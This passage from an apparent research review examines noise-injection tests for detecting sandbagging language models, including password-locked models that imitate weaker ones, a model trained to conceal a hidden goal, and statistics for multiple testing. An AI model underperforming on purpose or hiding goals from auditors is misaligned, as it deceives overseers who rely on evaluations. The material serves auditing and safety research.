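| 67% | 57% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 75% | 20% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
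| 80% | 6% | 46% | 13% |
| 85% | 1% | 98% | 90% |

Luck can explain the whole result only if the baseline was unlucky and two copies were lucky. A higher true accuracy makes the perfect scores more likely but the measured baseline less likely. If the true accuracy is 80%, both happen in about 0.8% of tests. The probability peaks at about 1.2%, when the true accuracy is around 83%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is much weaker than the figures of 0.3% and one in 300,000 imply, because both were calculated as if the measured baseline were exact.

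Several of the assumptions overstate the chance of a perfect score by luck. If neighbouring copies are nearly identical, the effective number of trials is below 500. With 50 effective trials, a model with 80% accuracy would produce at least one perfect score only 6% of the time. Heavy noise probably ruins some copies, which leaves fewer that could get every question right. Questions also differ in difficulty, which makes a perfect score less likely than if they were all equally hard and average accuracy were the same. If the model answered half the questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 38% of the time, its average would still be about 67%, but the chance of a perfect score among 500 copies would fall to about 0.01%.

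The second perfect score is also weaker evidence if both came from neighbouring strengths of the same noise vector, because the two results are then dependent and amount to little more than one success. A retest on 30 fresh questions would directly check whether the perfect scores were luck, since a copy with a true accuracy of 80% would get all 30 right only about once in 800 attempts.

Even if the noised copies really are better, the cause is still unknown. The simplest check is to give the unchanged model the same questions without the circumstances that encourage it to underperform. If it then answers nearly all of them correctly, the tester has a measure of its full ability, and the evidence of sandbagging hardly depends on noise. However, the noise test was meant to work without a comparison to the model's honest performance.

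Transcripts provide separate evidence that does not weaken as the number of noised copies grows. If the unchanged model works out the correct answer, writes that a high score would have bad consequences and then submits a wrong answer, its transcript is far more direct evidence of sandbagging than a high maximum score among the noised copies. The baseline transcripts therefore matter most for this purpose. The transcripts of the two perfect copies can show whether they solved the questions properly, but a reader who studies only those has selected the evidence by its result.

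Transcripts without such reasoning prove little. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, one of the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model. Its mistakes looked like the weaker model's ordinary ones, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in them.

### Sandbagging on instruction

Noise seems to work best on models whose prompts tell them to underperform. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project, reproduced the main effect with a different model and dataset. It tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 350 school mathematics problems. Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but one told the model to reason like a talented mathematician and the other told it to be much worse at mathematics than normal. The student added noise to every parameter, using ten seeds and five noise strengths.

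With some random seeds, the model with added noise performed at its usual level despite the instruction to do badly. Even if the noise had no effect and the model's true accuracy were 30%, the best of 50 independent runs would score about 5.5 points above that by luck.

The project also found that, under the sandbagging prompt, the model usually skipped its reasoning and wrote down a guess. Across the noised copies, accuracy was strongly correlated with how often the model skipped its reasoning. Under the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped it, however much noise the student added. In this experiment, the noise therefore recovered the hidden ability mostly by getting the model to write out its reasoning again.

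An honest model can also skip its reasoning, for example when a prompt asks for a short answer. Noise that restores the reasoning would then raise its score for the same reason. The improvement ratio cannot distinguish this model from one that underperforms deliberately, although a reader of the transcripts would quickly see that the reasoning had returned.

Sometimes a small amount of noise lowered the sandbagging model's score, and a larger amount of the same noise raised it. A tester who tried only one amount could therefore miss the increase. This is a good reason to test many amounts, even though each additional test is another chance for the score to rise by luck.

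### The UK AI Security Institute's follow-up

The audit that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025 includes a harder test on models trained to sandbag. They ran it after the game ended, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and learned to imitate a much smaller Llama model unless the input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on most tasks, while Oak did so mainly on hacking challenges. Oak's password was a small change in how the prompt listed the available tools.

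Taylor and colleagues used low-rank noise, in which the change to each large table of weights is the product of two much smaller random tables, rather than adding an independent random number to every weight. They first checked that this version reproduced the original effect on models instructed to sandbag, where it typically doubled the score. The kind of noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the weaker results on Cedar and Oak.

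For each model and task, the researchers increased the noise step by step, repeated the sweep with several seeds, and divided the best accuracy by the average accuracy without noise. They did the same with the password present. The passwords gave no help with the tasks, so the unlocked models served as a comparison without deliberate underperformance, which a real auditor would not have.

Gains were slightly larger on average on tasks where the models were sandbagging, with a mean ratio of 1.094 ± 0.116, compared with 1.038 ± 0.076 on tasks where they performed well (p = 0.018). But the spread within each group was larger than the difference between them, so a single ratio would be weak evidence of sandbagging. The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the results come from two models with the same origin and the analysis was not blind.

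The individual results were mixed. Cedar's best scores on a set of reasoning puzzles and a set of hard science questions were up to 1.25 times the baseline. The unlocked models also improved, though often by slightly less. Oak improved significantly on the same two sets, although its makers had not intended it to sandbag on either. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it may have been under-elicited there. They also cite Oak's improvement at tic-tac-toe as a success for the method, saying that Oak sandbags on that game. Elsewhere, they say it sandbags only on hacking challenges, which would make the tic-tac-toe improvement a false alarm.

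Some of the difference between locked and unlocked models could arise because the locked model's score is divided by a lower baseline. On the 78 hacking challenges, Cedar scored 31% when locked and 58% with its password. If noise had no effect and every run were independent, the best of ten noised copies would score, on average, about 1.26 times the baseline for the locked model and 1.15 times for the unlocked one. Actual gains from luck were probably smaller, since every copy faced the same challenges and stronger noise damages the model, but luck would still raise the locked model's ratio more.

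#### Sandbagging or under-elicitation

Taylor and colleagues also compared each ratio with how far the fine-tuned model had fallen below the original Llama model on the same task. The correlation was 0.74, so the size of the drop accounted for about 55% of the variation in the ratios. The relationship was similar for locked and unlocked models. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise detects under-elicitation in general, and that a model that has fallen well short of its earlier performance will tend to gain from noise whether or not the shortfall was deliberate.

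The correlation probably overstates this relationship because both measurements use each model's baseline score. The drop is the original model's score minus the baseline, and the ratio divides by the baseline, so a baseline that is low by chance makes both larger. A tester could avoid this by measuring the baseline in two separate runs and using one result for the drop and the other for the ratio. The similar pattern in the unlocked models would still count against treating a high ratio as a sign of intent.

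Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise injection might, "with great effort", have approached the results of training on a correct demonstration, but with false positives. The test is also expensive on long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it requires many runs.

A model that sandbags for reasons of its own might respond to noise differently than Cedar and Oak do. The AI Security Institute notes that its locked models are only a stand-in for such a model, which would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform. Noise might disrupt that reasoning more easily than it disrupts a trained habit. The large gains on prompted models fit this idea, but prompts and training differ in many other ways.

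### Noise in activations

Researchers can also add noise to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without changing its weights. Fabien Roger tried this in experiments in 2025, telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes in counting. Noise clearly helped the model answer arithmetic questions correctly when the model answered immediately, but helped only moderately when it reasoned first.

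The results were weaker for the password-locked mathematics model. The best of 100 noise vectors produced only a small gain when the model sampled its answers at random, and no gain when it always chose the most likely next word. One would expect roughly this pattern if luck in sampling caused much of the improvement. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each of the 32 problems, the best of 100 independent runs would solve eight on average, two and a half times the 3.2 expected from a single run.

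Roger also tested whether rare successes could help in training by sampling many answers from noised copies of the model, keeping the correct ones and training the model on them. Noise never really improved the results. It seems to have produced too few useful answers beyond those ordinary sampling already found.

In another experiment, auditors tried to make a model reveal a hidden goal. Its developers had trained it to pursue the goal, then to disclose nothing about it. The auditors asked the model what might explain its odd behaviour while adding the same random vector to its middle-layer activations at every position in the text. At the best noise strength they tested, about 0.7% of responses revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

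Adding noise raised the share of responses that revealed the goal from 0.15% to 0.7%, which the auditors did not consider a large improvement. For a 90% chance of seeing the goal, an auditor would need about 330 responses with noise, compared with about 1,500 without it. The 0.7% figure may also be inflated because it comes from the best noise strength, and the auditor would still have to recognise the true goal among the noised model's other statements about itself.

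One of the auditors later warned against drawing broad conclusions from the result. The extra training may have given the model a reflex to avoid the subject, and noise might leave a reflex intact while disrupting more deliberate concealment. The auditors had also tried only one way of adding noise.

### Work in 2026

Research in 2026 has tended to use noise as one of several ways to recover hidden abilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used noise at one fixed strength as one of its methods for testing models that conceal software vulnerabilities.

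*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) replaces random damage with targeted changes to attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between positions in a text. The researchers recorded the heads' activity on 400 questions under an honest prompt and a sandbagging prompt. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads that normally varied together became less closely connected. The researchers then switched off the heads whose connections had weakened most.

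To test whether damaging any heads would work as well, the researchers compared the targeted set with three controls, each made up of 20 random sets of the same size. One control drew from the whole model, another took the same number of heads from each layer, and the third chose heads with similar numbers of connections. The targeted set recovered more accuracy than each control's average in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

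The average is the right comparison because Niyigaba and colleagues chose the targeted heads by their connections, not by how much switching them off raised the score. If they had tried many sets of heads and kept the best, the right comparison would have been the best of equally many random sets. The 16 combinations are not 16 independent successes, because the four grouping methods probably pick many of the same heads.

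Targeted changes can recover far more than noise usually does. Tan and colleagues reset one direction at a single layer in models that sandbagged because of prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96% of the lost accuracy on held-out questions. The same change failed at every layer in models whose lock altered the whole internal state across many layers.

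Both methods need a condition in which the model is known to answer honestly. Niyigaba and colleagues used an honest prompt, and Tan and colleagues used honest prompts, passwords or the absence of a cue that the model was being evaluated. An auditor who suspects a model of sandbagging may not know how to produce such a condition. Random noise can produce a high score without it, but the auditor then cannot easily tell whether that score means sandbagging.

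## Real improvements from random noise in honest models

Random changes to the weights can improve many ordinary, honest models, at noise strengths that sandbagging tests also use. The noise test depends on this not happening, because a noised copy that keeps its lead on fresh questions is good evidence of sandbagging only if noise can't improve an honest model.

### How often noise helps

Gan and Isola call the share of random changes that improve a model by a given margin its solution density. For a margin *m*, it is

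δ(*m*) = P(*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*)

Here θ is the list of the model's weights, *s* is its score on a task, and ε is the random noise. They set the noise's strength, σ, to 0.001, which is within the range that Tice and colleagues tested.

In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose with size at several margins of improvement, including 5 points. Gan and Isola also made 500 noised copies of each model and counted how many did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, that share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

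A share of 60% is weaker evidence than it looks. If noise made no difference on average, about half the copies would still match or beat the original by luck, or more than half if the original's score was unluckily low. The result for the smallest model is clearer because nearly all its copies got worse, so the premise roughly holds there. A tester who checked the premise only on small honest models could therefore set the cut-off for large ones too low.

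Gan and Isola attribute the improvements to pretraining, which fits the weights to an average over many tasks, so they may not be the best weights for any one task. They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, some of its 1,000 noised copies continued a straight line much better than the original did. When trained only on lines, the network was already nearly perfect, and noise could not help. In the language models, noise that helped on one task tended to hurt on others.

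### The best single copy and the vote

Gan and Isola turned these improvements into a method called RandOpt:

1. Make up to 5,000 noised copies, with strengths between 0.001 and 0.003.
2. Score each copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. On each test question, give the answer that most of the 50 copies choose.

The test questions were not used to choose the copies, so luck in that choice cannot inflate the final score. The gains were still large. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, and OLMo3-7B Base rose from 31.3% to 59.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

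A sandbagging test, however, reports the single best noised copy rather than a vote, so the relevant figure is that copy's held-out score (*K* = 1, where *K* is the number of copies kept). *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) gives results for both methods on 25 pairs of model and task. On average, the best copy beat the unchanged model by 1.6 points and the vote beat it by 14.4. In nine pairs, the best copy did worse than the unchanged model. The table shows six of the 25 pairs, including the largest gain and the largest loss for a single copy.

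| Model and task | Unchanged | Best copy | Vote of 50 | Best copy / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8% | 74.4% | 85.0% | 1.15 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, OlympiadBench | 28.7% | 37.5% | 35.4% | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.7% | 9.1% | 52.7% | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.8% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 10.7% | 63.6% | 0.99 |
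| Llama-3.1-8B, OlympiadBench | 19.2% | 11.9% | 32.1% | 0.62 |

Most of the headline gain therefore comes from voting, but the rest is still large enough to concern an auditor. In six of the 25 pairs, the best copy's ratio exceeds 1.18, the lowest improvement ratio that Tice and colleagues found for a sandbagging model. Low baselines inflate most of these six ratios. The hardest to dismiss is that of OLMo3-7B-Instruct on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, because the model's baseline is moderate and its training data are public.

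Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, scaled the noise separately for each part of the network and found a similar gap. On Countdown, the unchanged Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 12.4%, the best single noised copy scored 16.2%, and a vote of 25 copies scored 39.1%. An evolution strategy, which takes many small steps guided by the scores of noised copies, brought a single model to 35.7% with the same number of evaluations. The best random copy therefore achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with a single set of weights.

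### How much of the best copy's lead is real

Estimates of the gain from a single copy vary widely between studies. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.3 points. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) gives Gan and Isola's own figure as 67.9%, a gain of about nine points. When Cendra and colleagues ran RandOpt with 1,000 copies, the gain was 4.6 points. I'd expect some variation, since the result depends on one copy chosen on 200 questions.

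Their runs also show how much of the best copy's apparent gain remains on the test questions. The table gives its gain on those questions and on the questions used to choose it, averaged over five runs.

| Task and model size | Gain on selection questions | Gain on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 13.6 | 2.4 |
| Countdown, 3B | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 4.3 | 0.2 |
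| GSM8K, 1.5B | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 5.3 | −1.2 |

On average, about 30% of the gain is real, but the share ranges from none to three-quarters. A tester cannot work out this share from the selection scores. The two largest selection gains, both on Countdown, shrank to about three points, while a gain half that size on GSM8K mostly remained.

Cendra and colleagues then scored all 200 copies from one GSM8K run on two further sets of questions. Over the lower three-quarters of the ranking, copies that scored higher in the selection also scored higher on the new questions. Near the top, selection accuracy rose from about 80% to 88% while test accuracy stayed at about 68%, so those last eight points were luck. But the unchanged model scores 61.5% on the same test set, so the top copies were still better by six or seven points, and a retest would confirm that improvement.

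Selecting copies on more questions makes the real gain larger. Using 1,000 questions instead of 200 raised the worst of nine runs from about 68% to 71% and the best from 71% to 73.5%. An auditor who asks more questions to avoid being fooled by luck will therefore also find better copies of honest models.

### Similar gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced Gan and Isola's gains in October 2026 and then tested whether they depend on the weights at all. Adding noise to a single layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct recovered much of the gain on Countdown. They then left all the weights unchanged and altered only the logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token (a word or word fragment) before picking one. For each trial, they drew one random number per token and added the same numbers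 to the logits at every step and on every question. This makes the model slightly more likely to use some tokens and less likely to use others.

With the same selection and voting, this fixed bias did about as well as noise in the weights. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance on 22 of 28 model-task pairs, and the bias did better on three of the others and worse on three. Even ordinary random sampling followed by a vote, with no selection, came close on the strongest model. Selection mattered more for weaker models because it removed unreliable voters.

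Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting can explain the gains without a neighbourhood full of expert models, though they don't rule out that one exists. Their measurements of single copies fit this explanation. On Countdown, the best noised copy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gained 11 points on the questions used to select it and 2.4 on held-out ones. On 200 held-out questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the unchanged model 67.7%, so selection contributed almost nothing and the rest of the small improvement came from noise in general.

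Either an expert copy or one that just has different word preferences can raise an honest model's score, so the distinction matters little to an auditor. But the result applies most directly to weak noise. A linear approximation of the noise's effect on the logits reproduced 90% of the changes in the model's preferred next token at a strength of 0.001, and only 25% at 0.006. Sandbagging tests use strengths up to 0.01, where noise may alter the computation in ways that a fixed bias does not reproduce.

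### Eighteen models on fresh questions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić ran the broadest check of single copies in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026). For each of 18 models, they made 300 noised copies at each of several noise strengths and scored them on 32 GSM8K questions. They then rescored the best 20 on 64 other questions. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the unchanged model by at least 10 points on the new questions.

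At least one expert turned up in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 selected copies qualified. Most of the rest had probably been lucky, though some may have improved by less than 10 points. With 32 questions and a model whose accuracy is 50%, chance alone would put the best of 300 equally good copies up to 25 points ahead.

The share of selected copies that were experts varied widely around the average. It was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, between 12% and 68% for six other models, and at most 3% for the remaining ten, which is small enough that it could be luck on a 64-question retest. All 20 copies also share one baseline score on those 64 questions, so a baseline that was low by chance would raise the whole group's share, though this is unlikely to explain 87%.

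Zhang and colleagues found that the best copy of Qwen2.5-3B gained only 1.6 points on the same benchmark. Differences in prompts or grading may explain why this gain was smaller. If so, how easily noise improves an honest model depends partly on how well the tester set up the evaluation.

Gröger and colleagues also propose a reason for such improvements. They trained adapters that add one fixed vector at each layer, whatever the question. Across 17 tasks and the 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard form of fine-tuning that trains about a hundred times as many parameters. Since the vectors carry no information about the particular question, the original network must already do most of the computation needed to answer it. In their account, noise produces an expert when it happens to push the model's internal state in a suitable direction.

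Tan and colleagues restored the hidden ability of most of their sandbagging models by resetting a single direction at one layer. If one constant shift can release ability in both honest and sandbagging models, there is no obvious way to tell them apart using random noise.

### Why fresh questions do not clear an honest model

Testing a noised copy on fresh questions can show that it really is better, but not why the unchanged model did worse. Correcting for the number of trials can't show why either, because the improvement is real.

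Suppose an honest model has a true accuracy of 50% and its best noised copy has a true accuracy of 55%. The auditor retests both on fresh questions and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 1% level.

| Fresh questions for each model | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% |

The statistical test works correctly, since the copy really is better. The alarm is false only if the auditor takes it as evidence of sandbagging, and a longer retest makes that mistake more likely. For example, OLMo3-7B-Instruct's gain on Countdown, from 64.8% to 74.4%, would be 4.7 standard errors if each model were retested on 1,000 fresh questions. Luck alone would produce a gain this large about once in 700,000 retests, so the result would remain significant even after correcting for 500 trials.

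The test's premise would still hold if the public models were secretly sandbagging. OLMo's open training record is evidence against this, and Gan and Isola give two more reasons to reject it. First, their method also improves a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, which seems too small to underperform strategically. Second, their method usually beat a vote over ordinary samples. They say such a vote might have recovered the ability of a model that only sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. The second reason is weaker because voting did much better in Dufour and colleagues' experiments, and it doesn't apply to a model that underperforms consistently.

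Answer format is a more likely cause. Gan and Isola tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a strict grader, and a vote of 50 copies scored 86.7%. Compared with the unchanged model, the vote gained 19.0 points from answers whose format became acceptable and 12.3 from answers that became correct, and it lost 0.7 points from answers that became wrong. The unchanged model therefore scored about 56%. If the grader had accepted that model's correct answers in the wrong format, the vote's lead would have shrunk from 31 points to about 12. Gan and Isola found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from format.

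Noise can raise a model's score without improving its understanding. One of the benchmarks asks models to sort chemical reactions into ten classes, and the most common class makes up 31.9% of the test. Dufour and colleagues measured 6.3% for the unchanged Qwen2.5-1.5B, an honest model. The vote of its noised copies scored five times as high, at exactly 31.9%, the same score a program would get by always naming the most common class. The auditor could have caught this by counting how often the copies gave each answer.

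### Large recoveries and changed transcripts

Few of the honest single copies above gained more than 10 points on held-out questions, so a defender of the noise test can reasonably argue that a leap from 20% to 80% would still look suspicious. But large honest gains do occur. In one of ten runs, Cendra and colleagues found a copy of Qwen2.5-3B that scored 34.5% on Countdown's test questions, against 15.5% for the original. They used a guided search that learns from earlier trials, which a plain noise test would not match, and they never found such a good copy again.

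Results from the 18 models can be used to estimate roughly how strongly a 10-point gain indicates sandbagging. Assume that none of them sandbags on school mathematics and that the top-ranked copy is no better than the other 19. An auditor who retested only the top copy would then see a gain of at least 10 points in about a fifth of these honest models. Even if every sandbagger showed such a gain, seeing one would multiply the odds of sandbagging by only five. If 1% of models sandbag, the probability would rise to about 5%. The true figure is probably lower, since the top copy should be somewhat better than the rest. A higher cut-off would give stronger evidence if honest models rarely reach it, but auditors would need to measure how often they do for the task, prompt and grader in use.

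An auditor may learn more from the kind of improvement than from its size. If the unchanged model's transcripts often give reasons to fail, and the noised copy's transcripts stop doing so as its score rises, better formatting would not explain the change. An auditor could extend Gan and Isola's sorting of answers by checking, for each question the copy newly gets right, whether the original made an ordinary mistake, used a bad format or gave a reason to answer wrongly. If it mostly gave reasons to answer wrongly, sandbagging is a much better explanation.

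The auditor should count such remarks in all the copies, including those whose scores fell, because noise that only shortens or garbles the reasoning will also remove them.

Performance on other tasks offers another clue. Honest improvements tend to be specialised, so a copy chosen on one task should often show no improvement on others. If one mechanism holds a model back on many tasks, a copy that breaks it should improve on several at once. This is a conjecture, and it has exceptions. Fixing a formatting problem can raise scores on every task with the same answer format, and a model may sandbag on only one subject, as Oak mostly did in Taylor and colleagues' game.

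## Corrections for having looked many times

A correction for multiple testing raises the standard of evidence to account for the number of trials. The exact calculation, *F*(*x*)^*N*, works only if the trials are independent and the tester knows how a single score varies by chance. Noise tests often violate both conditions, so testers need methods that assume less.

### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

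The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the comparisons. Three standard corrections keep it at or below a chosen level α by lowering the p-value threshold for each of the *N* trials.

| Correction | Largest p-value that counts as a finding | Assumption about the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | α/*N* | None |
| Šidák | 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*) | Independent, or positively dependent in certain ways |
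| Holm | α/(*N* − *k* + 1) for the *k*th smallest p-value, stopping at the first failure | None |

Bonferroni's correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Šidák's correction assumes that false alarms are independent and solves 1 − (1 − *a*)^*N* = α for *a*. The two hardly differ in practice. For 100 trials and a 5% error rate, the per-trial limits are 0.0500% and 0.0513%, and under either one the auditor's best sentence must score at least 67 out of 100.

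Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against α/*N*, the next against α/(*N* − 1), and so on. It finds everything that Bonferroni's correction finds and sometimes more, with the same protection against false alarms. But both methods test the smallest p-value against α/*N*, so a tester who reports only the best trial gains nothing by using Holm's.

All three corrections need a valid p-value for each trial and the true number of trials. If a tester runs 500 independent trials, discards the 400 least impressive and applies Bonferroni's correction for only 100, the false alarm rate is about 22% instead of 5%.

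These corrections reduce power, especially when the trials are correlated. In the earlier example of 100 runs on shared questions, with a correlation of 0.64 between scores, Bonferroni's correction at 5% would produce false alarms in only about 1.7% of audits. The cut-off is therefore stricter than necessary, and the auditor will miss some real effects. Replacing *N* with an effective number of trials could recover the lost power, but that number changes with the cut-off.

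### Limiting the share of false alarms

The false discovery rate is the average share of false findings among all the findings a tester reports, counting the share as zero when there are none. The Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps this rate below a limit *q* in three steps:

1. Sort the *N* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *r* for which the *r*th smallest p-value is at most *q* × *r*/*N*.
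3. Report the *r* results with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no *r* qualifies.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The method usually yields more findings than Holm's, but it allows some of them to be false as long as enough others are true.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level *q*, which is the wrong guarantee when each alarm is an accusation. Suppose a regulator audits 50 models and gets one p-value for each. Nine models are sandbagging so obviously that their p-values are almost zero, and the other 41 are honest. If *q* is 10%, the procedure flags a tenth model when the tenth smallest p-value is below 10% × 10/50, or 2%. At least one honest model will have a p-value that low about 56% of the time. More than half of such audits would therefore accuse an innocent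 developer, even though on average only about 8% of the flagged models are honest, which is within the 10% limit. Holm's method at 5% would accuse an innocent developer in fewer than 5% of audits.

The standard applied to one model also depends on how the others did. An honest model faces a limit of 2% when audited alongside nine obvious sandbaggers, but 0.2% when no other model looks suspicious. That difference is hard to justify to the developer.

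The false discovery rate is better suited to a list of leads that someone will investigate further, since a few false leads only waste time. If chance produced every result, any finding is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% then protects an honest model as well as Bonferroni's correction does. This protection weakens when some findings are real.

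### Repeating the whole search on shuffled data

A permutation test estimates what chance can produce by shuffling labels in the tester's own data, such as which model gave which answer. The data must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labels would not change the data's joint distribution if the null hypothesis were true.

To correct for a search, the tester shuffles the data and repeats the entire search:

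1. Run the search on the real data and record its largest score.
2. Shuffle the labels.
3. Run the same search on the shuffled data and record its largest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times.
5. Count the shuffled searches whose largest score is at least as high as the real one. Call this number *b*.
6. Report (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1) as the p-value.

Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains why basing the cut-off on the maximum score controls the family-wise error rate. When no effect is present, a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its largest score exceeds the cut-off. If the largest score exceeds the cut-off 5% of the time by chance, the family-wise error rate is therefore 5%. The trials do not have to be independent, as long as the shuffle preserves the relationships between them.

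Brain-imaging researchers have long used such tests, because one image can contain thousands of points to compare. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a standard introduction. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a method for analysing nerve fibres in brain scans, shuffles whole images so that neighbouring points stay together. It also strengthens signals that connected fibres share, and repeats this step for every shuffle.

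An auditor has to follow the same rule. Every choice made using the data belongs inside step 3, including the choice of layer, noise strength, scoring rule and which trials to discard. Suppose a tester tries 32 layers, picks the one with the most striking result and then shuffles the data at that layer alone. If the layers are independent, a test with a nominal 5% error rate will flag an honest model about 81% of the time.

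Prompt and scoring settings can matter just as much. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows that changing only the evaluation settings can produce all six possible rankings of three models on one benchmark. Settings fixed beforehand can stay the same in every shuffle, but a tester who chose them based on their results must repeat that selection each time.

### How small a p-value the shuffles can give

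The formula (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1) counts the real result as one of the arrangements. If the null model is true and there are no ties, the real maximum is equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that at most *b* shuffled maxima exceed it is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions for this to be exact, including that the shuffles differ from one another and from the original. Allowing repeats makes the p-value slightly too large, which is safer than making it too small.

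Many programs use *b*/*B* instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that this usually raises the false alarm rate. With 100 shuffles and a nominal rate of 1%, the actual rate is 2/101, or about 2%.

The larger danger is a p-value of exactly zero, which stays at zero however many trials the tester corrects for. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will score higher than all their shuffles. *b*/*B* gives these genes p-values of zero, so all 30 would still be significant after Bonferroni's or Holm's correction.

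The smallest p-value that *B* shuffles can give is 1/(*B* + 1), so a tester needs at least 99 shuffles to reach 1%, and many more for a stable answer. Correcting for several audits raises that minimum. Taylor and colleagues' game had 21 pairings of model and task, so a separate permutation test for each, with Bonferroni's correction at 5%, would need at least 419 shuffles per pairing.

### Fitting the tail when shuffles are expensive

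Shuffling stored answers costs almost nothing, but some searches have to retrain or rerun a model for every shuffle. Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues (2009), in *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values*, reduced the number needed by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest shuffled values. If at least ten shuffles match or beat the real result, they simply count them. Otherwise, they follow these steps:

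1. Take the 250 largest shuffled values and set a threshold just below them.
2. Fit the distribution to the amounts by which those values exceed the threshold.
3. Test the fit. If it is poor, drop the ten smallest of the values and try again.
4. Multiply the share of shuffles above the threshold by the fitted probability of an excess at least as large as the real one.

The method was tested on distributions with known p-values. The table shows roughly how many shuffles it took for the estimates to settle near those values.

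| True p-value | Counting | Tail fit, normal distribution | Tail fit, exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 4,100 | 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 35,000 | 23,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.00001 | 260,000 | 62,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | over 1 million | 560,000 | 230,000 |

The fit reduces the work by a useful but not enormous amount, and it adds an assumption about values more extreme than any the tester has seen. Ordinary counting with a few thousand shuffles is enough for a false alarm rate of 1% or 5%.

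*Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2016) compared six shortcuts and recommended the tail fit for p-values corrected for a whole search. The fit's error rates were right on average, but with few shuffles it was more likely than some of the other methods to give a different decision from a long reference run on the same data.

The fit can also bring back the zero p-value. When the estimated shape parameter ξ is negative, the fitted tail ends at a finite point, and any observed result beyond that point gets zero probability. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by forcing the tail to end beyond the observed result. The p-value then depends partly on the margin between the two, which makes the calculation unstable if it is too small and the p-value too cautious if it is too large. The researchers chose the formula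 for the margin by simulation.

### What a noise test can shuffle

The results of a noise test form a table with a row for each question and a column for the unchanged model and each of its noised copies. Each cell records whether the answer was right or wrong. If noise makes no difference and all the models sample their answers at random, the unchanged model is equivalent to a noised copy. The tester can then shuffle the results within each row, which preserves the difficulty of each question.

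Suppose 500 noised copies of a model each answer 100 questions. The unchanged model scores 50 and the best copy scores 62. On half of the questions, 90% of the models are right, and on the other half, 10% are.

In a shuffled table, each column's score averages 50 with a standard deviation of 3, and the best of 500 averages about 59. The best copy leads the column labelled "unchanged" by 12 points or more in about 24% of shuffles. With 999 shuffles, *b* would be around 240 and the p-value about 0.24, so luck could easily produce a lead this large. The lead would have to reach about 16 points for a p-value below 0.05.

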